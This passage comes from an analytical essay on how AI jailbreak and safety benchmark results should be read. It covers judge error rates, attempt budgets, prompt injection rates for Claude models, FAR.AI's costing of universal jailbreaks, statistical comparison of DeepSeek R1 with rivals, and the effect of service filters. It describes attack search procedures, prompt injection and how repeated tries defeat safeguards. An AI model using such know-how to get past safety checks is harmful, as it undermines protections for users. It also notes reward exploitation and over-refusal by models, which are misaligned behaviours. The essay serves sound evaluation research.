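*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench prompts, and collected 6,642 human labels. They then tested four judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. On average the judges scored only slightly higher. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on replies to unaltered prompts ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on the model. A panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed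 almost unanimously and were still wrong.

The difference is probably due mainly to the choice of replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labelling only for replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This avoided labelling thousands of obvious refusals, but it left the replies that automated judges are most likely to get wrong.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still do no better than chance on the hard cases. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, and that 20 of the remaining 100 are real successes. A judge that gets every refusal right and tosses a coin for the rest will be right about 950 times, an accuracy of 95%, but will report about 50 successes instead of 20. The absence of easy refusals can't be the full explanation for the judges' close-to-chance results, since Mu's second set also left out refusals and the judges mostly did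 well on it. Still, "close to chance" describes their performance on a difficult selection of replies, so readers can't assume it applies to every published ASR.

### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the ASR to the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the two equally vulnerable models in the example, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal 0.5.

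The correction needs a sample of replies that people have labelled, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 that reports a rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 labelled examples to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. The correction also assumes that the TPR is higher than the FPR. When the two are close, the formula divides by a number near zero, so a small error in either rate can cause a very large error in the result.

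Using another model's error rates is even riskier. If a tester averaged the judge's error rates over the two models in the example and used a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23 for both, the corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which AI judges marked biology exam questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The same arithmetic applies to safety testing, so the safest course is to label some replies from every model in the comparison.

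A reported rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitored customer transactions, points out that if a judge misses most failures, a 0% result is almost no evidence of the true rate, and no formula can fix that without human labels. The approach in *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, therefore seems sensible. It keeps the uncorrected estimate as the main result and gives the corrected one alongside it, to show how much the judge's errors might affect the result.

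This form of the correction also works only when the judge scores one reply per prompt. Many studies collect several replies and count the prompt as a success if the judge flags any of them, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of failures, independently each time, and scores 50 replies per prompt, the measured ASR will be about 64% even if the model never complied.

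## How do the number of attempts and the attacker's budget change the score?

Collecting several replies per prompt raises the attack success rate (ASR) even when the judge makes no mistakes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a request today that it refused yesterday. A tester can count a base prompt as a success if one attempt works, or if any of *K* attempts works. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them works is

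$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

because $(1-p)^K$ is the chance that all of them fail. A model that gives in once in a hundred tries has an ASR of 1% on a single attempt. With 392 attempts per prompt, its ASR is about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat because it gave one method many more attempts than the other. The researchers who ran the comparison reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. For their own method, they collected 392 replies to each prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For the rival, they generated one reply per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The rival method had produced 500 successive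 versions of its attack for each prompt, so the researchers could have made the test fairer by trying 392 of those versions and counting any success. The newer method might still have scored higher, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell.

*JailbreakRadar* has a similar problem. It gave its attack methods about 50 tries at each question but gave the unaltered questions only one. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 questions, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% of them got at least one reply that counted as a success. In *JailbreakRadar*, the best of the 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the small gap between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the 160 questions also didn't deserve a refusal, so the 83% is weak evidence of harm. But it does show that much of the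 attack methods' apparent success could have come from repeated tries.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and these results are now history as far as the models are concerned. The arithmetic applies to any model.

### When the average misleads

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. For example, one model might comply with any harmful request 10% of the time, while another always complies with the same 10% of requests and never with the rest. On a single attempt, both have an ASR of 10%. After 50 attempts per prompt, the first model's ASR is 99.5%, while the second's is still 10%.

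Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied the settings that control how Llama 2 picks its words. The average single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose considerably under some of them. Those settings lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

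Prompt injection test results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how far a real model can depart from the formula. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Anthropic published the results in a chart, and Willison (2025) transcribed them in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The last column below gives the formula's result for ten attempts if every target is equally vulnerable.

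| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Formula for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% |

For 100 attempts, the formula gives about 99% for Opus 4.5, far above the measured 63%. The most likely reason is that some targets are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, almost exactly as the chart shows. Three numbers aren't enough to prove that the targets divide so neatly, and the same approach fits Gemini 3 Pro less well, giving 71% at ten attempts. But if something like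 it holds for Opus 4.5, a thousand attempts would achieve little more than a hundred, and the useful next step would be to find out what the vulnerable targets have in common.

The number of attempts also changes how the models compare, so a company could truthfully advertise any of several gaps between them. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 with one attempt, but about 1.5 times with a hundred. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are level with one attempt and four points apart with a hundred.

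### What the Opus 4.5 figures measured

VentureBeat mislabeled 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as coding results, which matters because Anthropic ran a separate coding test with very different results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly attributes the three figures to a benchmark by Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's system card, the safety document it published with the model, this benchmark covers agents that use tools. Gray Swan built it from attacks that thousands of expert red teamers submitted to a competition, and kept those that worked on several models. So 4.7% is the success rate of attacks already known to be strong, and an ordinary malicious web page would presumably succeed less often.

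In the coding test, an automated attacker that learns from its failures succeeded against Opus 4.5 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200. When the model reasoned at length before acting, the rates were 0.3% and 10.0%. For the older Sonnet 4.5, without the extra reasoning, they were 29.9% and 87.5%.

The system card also reports tests of agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, with and without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. For Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the safeguards cut the attack success rate for a single attempt from 28.4% to 18.9%. With 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. That increase may reflect a single scenario rather than a weaker model, because every 200-attempt rate in the comparison is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests a test of only about 14 scenarios.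 Still, a safeguard that stops a third of single-attempt attacks may do very little against an attacker who can keep trying.

A stronger attacker can raise the attack success rate even if the number of attempts stays the same. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted all 200 attempts in the screen test, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that in a similar test of its successor, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. The percentages alone don't show whether the newer model is weaker or the attacks are better.

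More recent models look much more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The chance of at least one success can only rise with more attempts, so 2.0% after 15 would be a large improvement on 33.6% after ten if the attacks were equally strong.

### How many attempts should count?

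The right success rate to use depends on the threat model. According to VentureBeat, a phishing campaign reaches millions of users once each, while a state-backed attacker may try thousands of variations on one target. The single-attempt rate suits the phishing campaign, and the hundred-attempt rate suits a persistent attacker only if nothing stops them first. A developer that suspends accounts after a run of suspicious requests may cut them off at the tenth attempt. A test that sends prompts straight to the model, without an account that could be suspended, won't measure that protection.

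If a study doesn't give the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects an attack that usually works or one that was tried many times. Cisco's definition of attack success rate in its 2025 test of DeepSeek R1, for example, doesn't specify the number of tries. If the attack had 100 independent tries at each of the 50 prompts, R1 would almost certainly have scored 100% even if each try had only a 10% chance of working. It would also have scored 100% if nearly every first try worked. The difference matters a lot to anyone worried about casual misuse, but perhaps not to anyone worried about a determined attacker.

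The simplest remedy is to give every attack the same number of tries and report the ASR at each number along the way. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, do this for 11 attack methods. Their unit is the target call, meaning one reply from the model under attack. With *n* requests and a budget of *B* calls for each, they define

$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le b \le B} G(x_i,\, y_{i,b})$$

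where $y_{i,b}$ is the model's reply to the *b*-th attempt at request $x_i$ and *G* is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The maximum is 1 if any attempt worked.

He and colleagues chose target calls as the unit because every attack has to make them and anyone can count them. Outsiders can't measure the computing power that a closed model uses, and developers limit how often a customer may call a model. Counting target calls leaves out other resources the attacker uses. Some methods use a second AI model to plan the attack, and the method that needed the fewest target calls overall relied heavily on one.

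On 200 HarmBench prompts, rankings changed with the budget. With five calls per prompt against the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, one method scored 60.5% and another scored 43.5%. With 100 calls, the second method led by 96.0% to 91.5%. If a paper had reported only one of these budgets, the choice of budget would have determined which method appeared stronger.

The study ranks attacks, but its figures suggest that the attacker's budget can also change how models rank. The method that succeeded on 96.0% of prompts against Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 93.0% against the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so the larger model looks slightly safer. But the attack used an average of 27.4 calls per prompt on the smaller model and 23.0 on the larger, counting each failure as the full 100 calls. Since the larger model had more failures, its average can be lower only if the attack succeeded in fewer calls on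 many of the other prompts. At some smaller budget, the larger model must therefore have had the higher attack success rate. The final gap is only six prompts out of 200, and I would not choose between the two models based on it.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Attempts cost money, so a tester can also ask how much an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, did this in July 2026 for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used 72 requests in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

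The team assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random from a library of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining candidates on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, then tested those that passed on all 72.

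| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are averages: what the team spent on testing a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who tries candidates one by one, screens each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that passes. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

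$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[8 + s\,(103 - 8)\big] \times \frac{1}{u} \times r$$

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that survive the screening, *u* is the share that pass both stages, and *r* is a correction for near-duplicates. If an attempt costs two cents, a tenth of candidates survive the screening, one in 50 passes both stages and none are duplicates, the attacker needs 17.5 attempts per candidate and 50 candidates, which comes to $17.50.

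The two methods can give very different prices. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while the model of a one-by-one attacker puts it at $206. The ranking of the AI models is more stable than the dollar figures. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest.

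These prices exclude the attacker's time and the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit. Skill also made a large difference. About 6% of the random candidates were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

Working time is another way to measure an attacker's budget. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, broke every system they tried, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. A final attack success rate of 100% for every model would not have shown that improvement.

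### What "none found" means

The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a minimum cost calculated from a statistical limit on the success rate, not a measured price. Timm and colleagues use this limit when a search finds nothing, because their formula would otherwise divide by zero. When 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 candidates of that kind would succeed.

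The estimate is $14,200 for both models, and also for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the search also found nothing. It stays the same when the attacker skips the screening, although skipping it raises the other estimates several-fold. The figure is best read as a common label for "none found", and it can't show which of the two stronger models is harder to break.

The same 1,000 candidates produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and none on Claude Fable 5. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the results do support a comparison between the two models. In July 2026, anyone relying on cheap, widely known techniques would have found Grok 4.5 much easier to misuse.

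The results from Timm and colleagues offer much less assurance about other attackers. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also didn't test agents. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not have counted, nor would one that reliably got an answer to a single very dangerous request.

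The judge's errors make the 75% bar harder to reach. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, and at that rate even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and fail. In practice the errors must be less even, because the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. There is also no sign that the judge missed many successes on the stronger models, since people found no real jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

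Skilled testers have broken models on which FAR.AI's search found nothing. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. When FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5, it found no universal jailbreak. The update may explain this result, or FAR.AI's candidate jailbreaks might have failed even without it.

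OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own processors, that would cost $1.4 million, about a hundred times the $14,200 on the leaderboard. According to Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

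## Was the model compared with the right models, under the same conditions?

Two models tested with the same judge and the same number of attempts can still score differently by luck. In Cisco's 2025 test, the attack succeeded on all 50 prompts with DeepSeek R1 and on 48 with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. A different sample of 50 HarmBench prompts might have produced a tie, or a worse result for Llama than for DeepSeek.

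### What chance can explain

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The textbook version fails at the extremes. For 50 successes out of 50 it runs from 100% to 100%, as if 50 prompts had settled the matter. The Wilson interval copes better. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of prompts and $z$ is 1.96, its two ends are

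$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For R1, this gives an interval of 0.964 ± 0.036, or about 93% to 100%. The table shows the interval for all six models and a p-value from Fisher's exact test, which is the probability of a gap from R1 at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally vulnerable.

| Model | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval | p-value against R1 |
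|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 93% to 100% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 87% to 99% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 74% to 93% | 0.012 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 50% to 76% | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 24% to 50% | below 0.001 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 16% to 40% | below 0.001 |

R1 and Llama have 100 results between them, two of which are blocked prompts. If the choice of model made no difference, both blocked prompts would come from the same model about 49% of the time, which is the p-value for the comparison with Llama.

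So the test gives strong evidence that R1 was easier to attack than Gemini, Claude or o1-preview, and almost none that it was easier to attack than Llama. The evidence for GPT-4o is less clear. Its p-value passes the usual 5% threshold, but comparing R1 with five models gives five chances of a false positive, and the strictest common correction lowers the threshold to 1%. R1 may still have been easier to attack than Llama, whose true attack success rate could have been as low as 87%.

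More prompts would have made a real difference between the models easier to detect. Suppose Llama's true block rate is 4% and R1's is zero. The difference becomes statistically significant once Llama has blocked six prompts. With 150 prompts per model, Llama would block six on average, so the chance of detecting the difference is only slightly better than even. With about 200, the chance is 80%. HarmBench has enough prompts for a test of that size. Cisco's whole assessment cost less than $50, so a test four times as large would have cost less than $200 at the same price per prompt.

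It also helps to give every model the same prompts, as Cisco appears to have done, because one model may get an easier set if the prompts are drawn separately. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 prompts with Model A and 50 of 100 with Model B. From the totals alone, the p-value is about 0.20. But suppose both models faced the same prompts, and the attack worked on A every time it worked on B, plus ten more times. If the models were equally vulnerable, all ten disagreements would go the same way only about twice in a thousand tests. If the models instead disagreed on 50 prompts, with the attack working only on A for 30 and only on B for 20, the p-value would again be about 0.20. Readers can compare models this way only if the tester publishes the result for each prompt. The comparison wouldn't help in R1's case, because R1 and Llama differed only on the two prompts that Llama blocked.

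Some prompts are also more informative than others. A request that every model refuses doesn't help rank them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied a statistical method from exam design to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. The prompts they selected reproduced the full benchmark scores more accurately than random samples of the same size. For several benchmarks, about ten prompts were enough if the tester chose each one based on the earlier answers. A ten-prompt test would still share any faults in the benchmark it came from.

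These calculations account only for the uncertainty from choosing prompts at random. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which describes an industry safety test, also lists errors by the judge and variation in a model's replies to the same prompt as sources of uncertainty. Chouldechova and colleagues worry mainly about systematic errors, which a larger sample doesn't remove. If the judge were biased, testing 10,000 prompts would give a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

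### Compared with what?

Cisco contrasted R1 with "other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". For Llama, that meant blocking two prompts. The written results name only one rival, o1. A writer could accurately have reported from Cisco's table either that the attack worked almost four times as often on R1 as on o1-preview, or that both open-weight models in the test failed almost completely. These statements would give readers very different impressions of R1. One of the first comments under Cisco's post pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1.

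The right comparison depends on the decision someone has to make. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers should compare R1 with Llama, because it can't download o1-preview. A company choosing a chat service for its staff should compare chat services. An official who wants to know whether R1's release made crime easier needs to know what criminals could already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the least secure advanced models available. By that reasoning, R1 added little danger if Llama, which was already free to download, would comply just as readily, unless R1's answers were more useful to criminals. An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how useful the answers are.

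Judging a whole class of models by one member is risky. Oathout and colleagues conclude that open-weight models "answer much of what frontier models refuse". Their company, Scale AI, tested six models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse in September 2026. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. The gaps and the set of prompts are large, but the worst performer shouldn't be taken as typical of open-weight models.

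A wider comparison came out in December 2026, when the evaluation company Arena published its first safety ranking of AI agents. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in 3.6%. Arena's test and Scale AI's differ too much to compare their percentages directly. Still, given a twelvefold spread among open-weight models, a buyer learns fairly little about a model's safety just from knowing that it is open-weight.

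Arena had not yet tested closed models such as GPT and Claude, and it describes the ranking as a comparison among open-weight models, so Inkling's first place is no evidence that it is safer than any closed model. Cisco also limited a later study to eight open-weight models. MLCommons grades systems against a reference set of available models, and a good grade means that a system presents about as much risk as that set, or less. If the whole set is weak, a good grade is easy to earn. Developers often compare a new model with their own previous one, which can show improvement but not whether the new model is secure.

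### A model or a service

A hosted service such as ChatGPT consists of a model and whatever its developer has added around it. DeepSeek's own tests show how much these additions can affect safety. On the official service, a list of keywords flags conversations that may be risky. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then reviews those conversations against safety rules, and the service can withdraw the reply. *DeepSeek-R1* gives HarmBench scores with and without this system. Higher scores indicate safer responses, and the scores for other companies' models include any filters those companies use.

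| Model | Safety score with filters | Safety score without DeepSeek's filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.3% | 35.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | |

R1 beats o1 with its filter but comes last by a wide margin without it. DeepSeek, which has an interest in how its model looks, attributes R1's poor showing to copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. But the model and the prompts are the same in both columns, so the filter accounts for the 54-point difference.

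On 1,120 questions that DeepSeek itself wrote, the filter cut the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised the share of outright rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%.

R1 also displays its reasoning before it answers. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and judged only the final answer, R1's unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35% to 58%. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, so a judge who reads everything on the screen has more text to object to from R1 than from o1. Whether that comparison is fair depends on the type of harm. Bomb-making instructions are just as dangerous in the reasoning as in the answer, but an insult in the reasoning only affects customers who can see it.

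Cisco's post doesn't specify whether it ran R1 on DeepSeek's service or as a downloaded copy, though 50 successes out of 50 suggest that no separate filter blocked the prompts. Cisco credits o1's better result to its "model guardrails", but a tester who reaches o1 through OpenAI's service can't easily tell whether the model refused a prompt or another part of the service blocked it.

Testers can examine a closed model without its safety filters if the developer cooperates. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside evaluators had access to a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters switched off. Testing that version against a downloaded open-weight model would compare the models themselves, without Google's filters affecting the result.

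### Settings, versions and tailored attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a model's settings as part of the system being tested. These include the temperature, the maximum length of a reply and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A bank might use a system prompt to restrict its chatbot to banking, and a test without that prompt would miss a protection that the bank's customers normally have. Giving one model a cautious system prompt and its rival none would be unfair to the rival.

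Identical settings aren't always fair either. Cisco, for example, tested all the models at a temperature of 0, which DeepSeek's researchers avoided for R1. Testers can instead run each model as its developer recommends, which is closer to what users and attackers will encounter.

Tests that share a benchmark's name can use different methods. The Stanford leaderboard for the prompts by Mazeika and colleagues involves no attack and uses a different judge from the original study. If a new model fails on 10% of the prompts there, we can't compare that with Cisco's 100% for R1 and conclude that the new model is ten times safer.

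Model names can be just as misleading. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), jailbreaks succeeded 66.7% of the time against the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 and 34.4% of the time against V3.1, which DeepSeek released that August. A headline about "DeepSeek V3" could have referred to either. Testers can keep a copy of the exact version they tested if the model is open-weight, but the developer of a hosted model can change it without telling anyone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical method can detect such changes from the model's answers.

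The attack may also suit one model better than another. Testers develop a direct attack on the model they are testing and a transfer attack on a different one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 could generate jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and transferred to small Gemma and Llama models. But an attack will usually work best on the model it was built for. If a tester spends a week refining an attack on R1 and then runs it unchanged on five rivals, R1 will probably look the least safe even if all six models are equally vulnerable.

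"The same conditions" can mean the same inputs or the same effort. FAR.AI chose the same inputs for its leaderboard, running one set of attacks against all four models. Outsiders can check this fairly easily, but a developer may already have trained its model against well-known attacks, which would make the model look stronger than it would against an attacker who adapts. The same effort means giving attackers the same time, skill and number of attempts against each model, and letting them adapt their attacks to each one. This is closer to how a determined criminal would behave, but harder to verify because skill is hard to hold constant.

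### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index of 1 December 2026, one of the newest rankings, deliberately compares services with bare models. It combines five evaluations, four of them adapted from public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether a model's refusals hold up against common attacks. The original *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 adversarial prompts that experts wrote about threats to national security and public safety, each with its own marking criteria.

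Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context matters a lot. This avoids many arguments about what a model should refuse, but it also means a high score is no evidence about how a model handles private data.

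The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The size of that weight can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 88% and answers 98%. If refusals carry two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary average, the first model scores about 87 and the second about 91. If refusals carry four-fifths, the first scores 90.8 and the second 90. With the two-thirds weight, a program that refused everything would still score 67, so readers should look at both shares as well as the total.

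Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without a separate classifier for unsafe content. Its stated aim is to simulate how a motivated attacker could use each model. The choice makes sense for that purpose, because attackers have no reason to add a classifier that would block their requests to an open-weight model, but they can't remove the one a developer runs on a proprietary model.

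Unfiltered models are also common in practice. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters report, describes how the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of open-source models running outside the major platforms' guardrails. The index's scores may even be too favorable to open-weight models. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes how researchers tampered with 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. An attacker who does that faces neither a filter nor the refusals that the index counts.

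However, Artificial Analysis also wants the index to help users and decision-makers choose a model, and the set-up doesn't match what many of them would run. A hospital choosing between a closed service and an open-weight model on its own computers would probably put a filter around the open-weight model, as DeepSeek recommends for R1. But the index tests the closed service with its filters and the open-weight model without one. If the open-weight model scores 20 points lower, the hospital can't tell how much of that gap its own filter would close. In DeepSeek's HarmBench results, adding a filter closed the whole gap between R1 and o1.

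An official worried about misuse should prefer the index's current set-up. A buyer also needs a second score for each open-weight model, measured with a standard filter in place. It would also help to know how often the closed models refused requests themselves and how often the service blocked requests before the model could respond. Artificial Analysis draws that distinction in its launch article, and anyone comparing how well developers trained their models should start with it.

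### Did cheap training weaken R1's safeguards?

Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training may have compromised R1's safety needs a much stricter comparison than a ranking does. The six models in its table came from five developers and differed in cost, size, training data, safety training and filters. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of cost, and testing on 5,000 prompts instead of 50 wouldn't change that.

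The before-and-after comparison, between R1 and the model it was trained from, has a complication. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that R1 started from V3-Base, which had learned to continue text from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek had not yet trained V3-Base to refuse harmful requests, so it had few safeguards for the later training to damage. A better comparator is V3, the chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base by a more conventional route. Several tests include both:

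| Source | What the rate measures | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | HarmBench failures, no filter | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions, no filter | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* | Questions in Chinese that the model should have refused but didn't | 40.2% | 32.4% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | Successful jailbreaks, later versions of both models | 66.7% | 39.6% |

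DeepSeek's tests make R1 look less safe than V3, which agrees with the evidence from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. Copyright can't explain the whole difference, because R1 also gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of DeepSeek's questions about illegal activity, compared with 17.3% for V3. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* and *FlagEval Findings Report* both found R1 safer than V3. However, DeepSeek may have improved R1's refusals before the FlagEval tests, which would make that result a poor guide to the original R1. On balance, the R1 that Cisco tested was probably less safe than V3 in English.

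If R1 did worse on safety than other models in a fair comparison, the cause could be too little safety training rather than its reasoning training. DeepSeek did train R1 on safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. But it used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use could teach the model to exploit the reward.

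Results from other reasoning models are also evidence that reasoning training doesn't have to ruin a model's safeguards. In the FlagEval tests, jailbreaks succeeded only 2.1% of the time on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. V3.1 can run with or without step-by-step reasoning, and jailbreaks succeeded 25.0% of the time with it and 34.4% without. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 96 prompts. If so, jailbreaks succeeded on V3.1 24 times with reasoning and 33 times without, a difference that could easily be chance.

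*RealSafe-R1* (2025) gave R1 models, including a smaller 32B version, more safety training, after which they refused requests that the originals had answered. This suggests that DeepSeek could have made its reasoning model more cautious if it had wanted to, although it doesn't show why the original was less cautious. Not every new refusal is an improvement. For example, when asked about ways of executing a person, the original model answered with methods that states have used, which a history teacher might reasonably want to know, and the retrained model refused.

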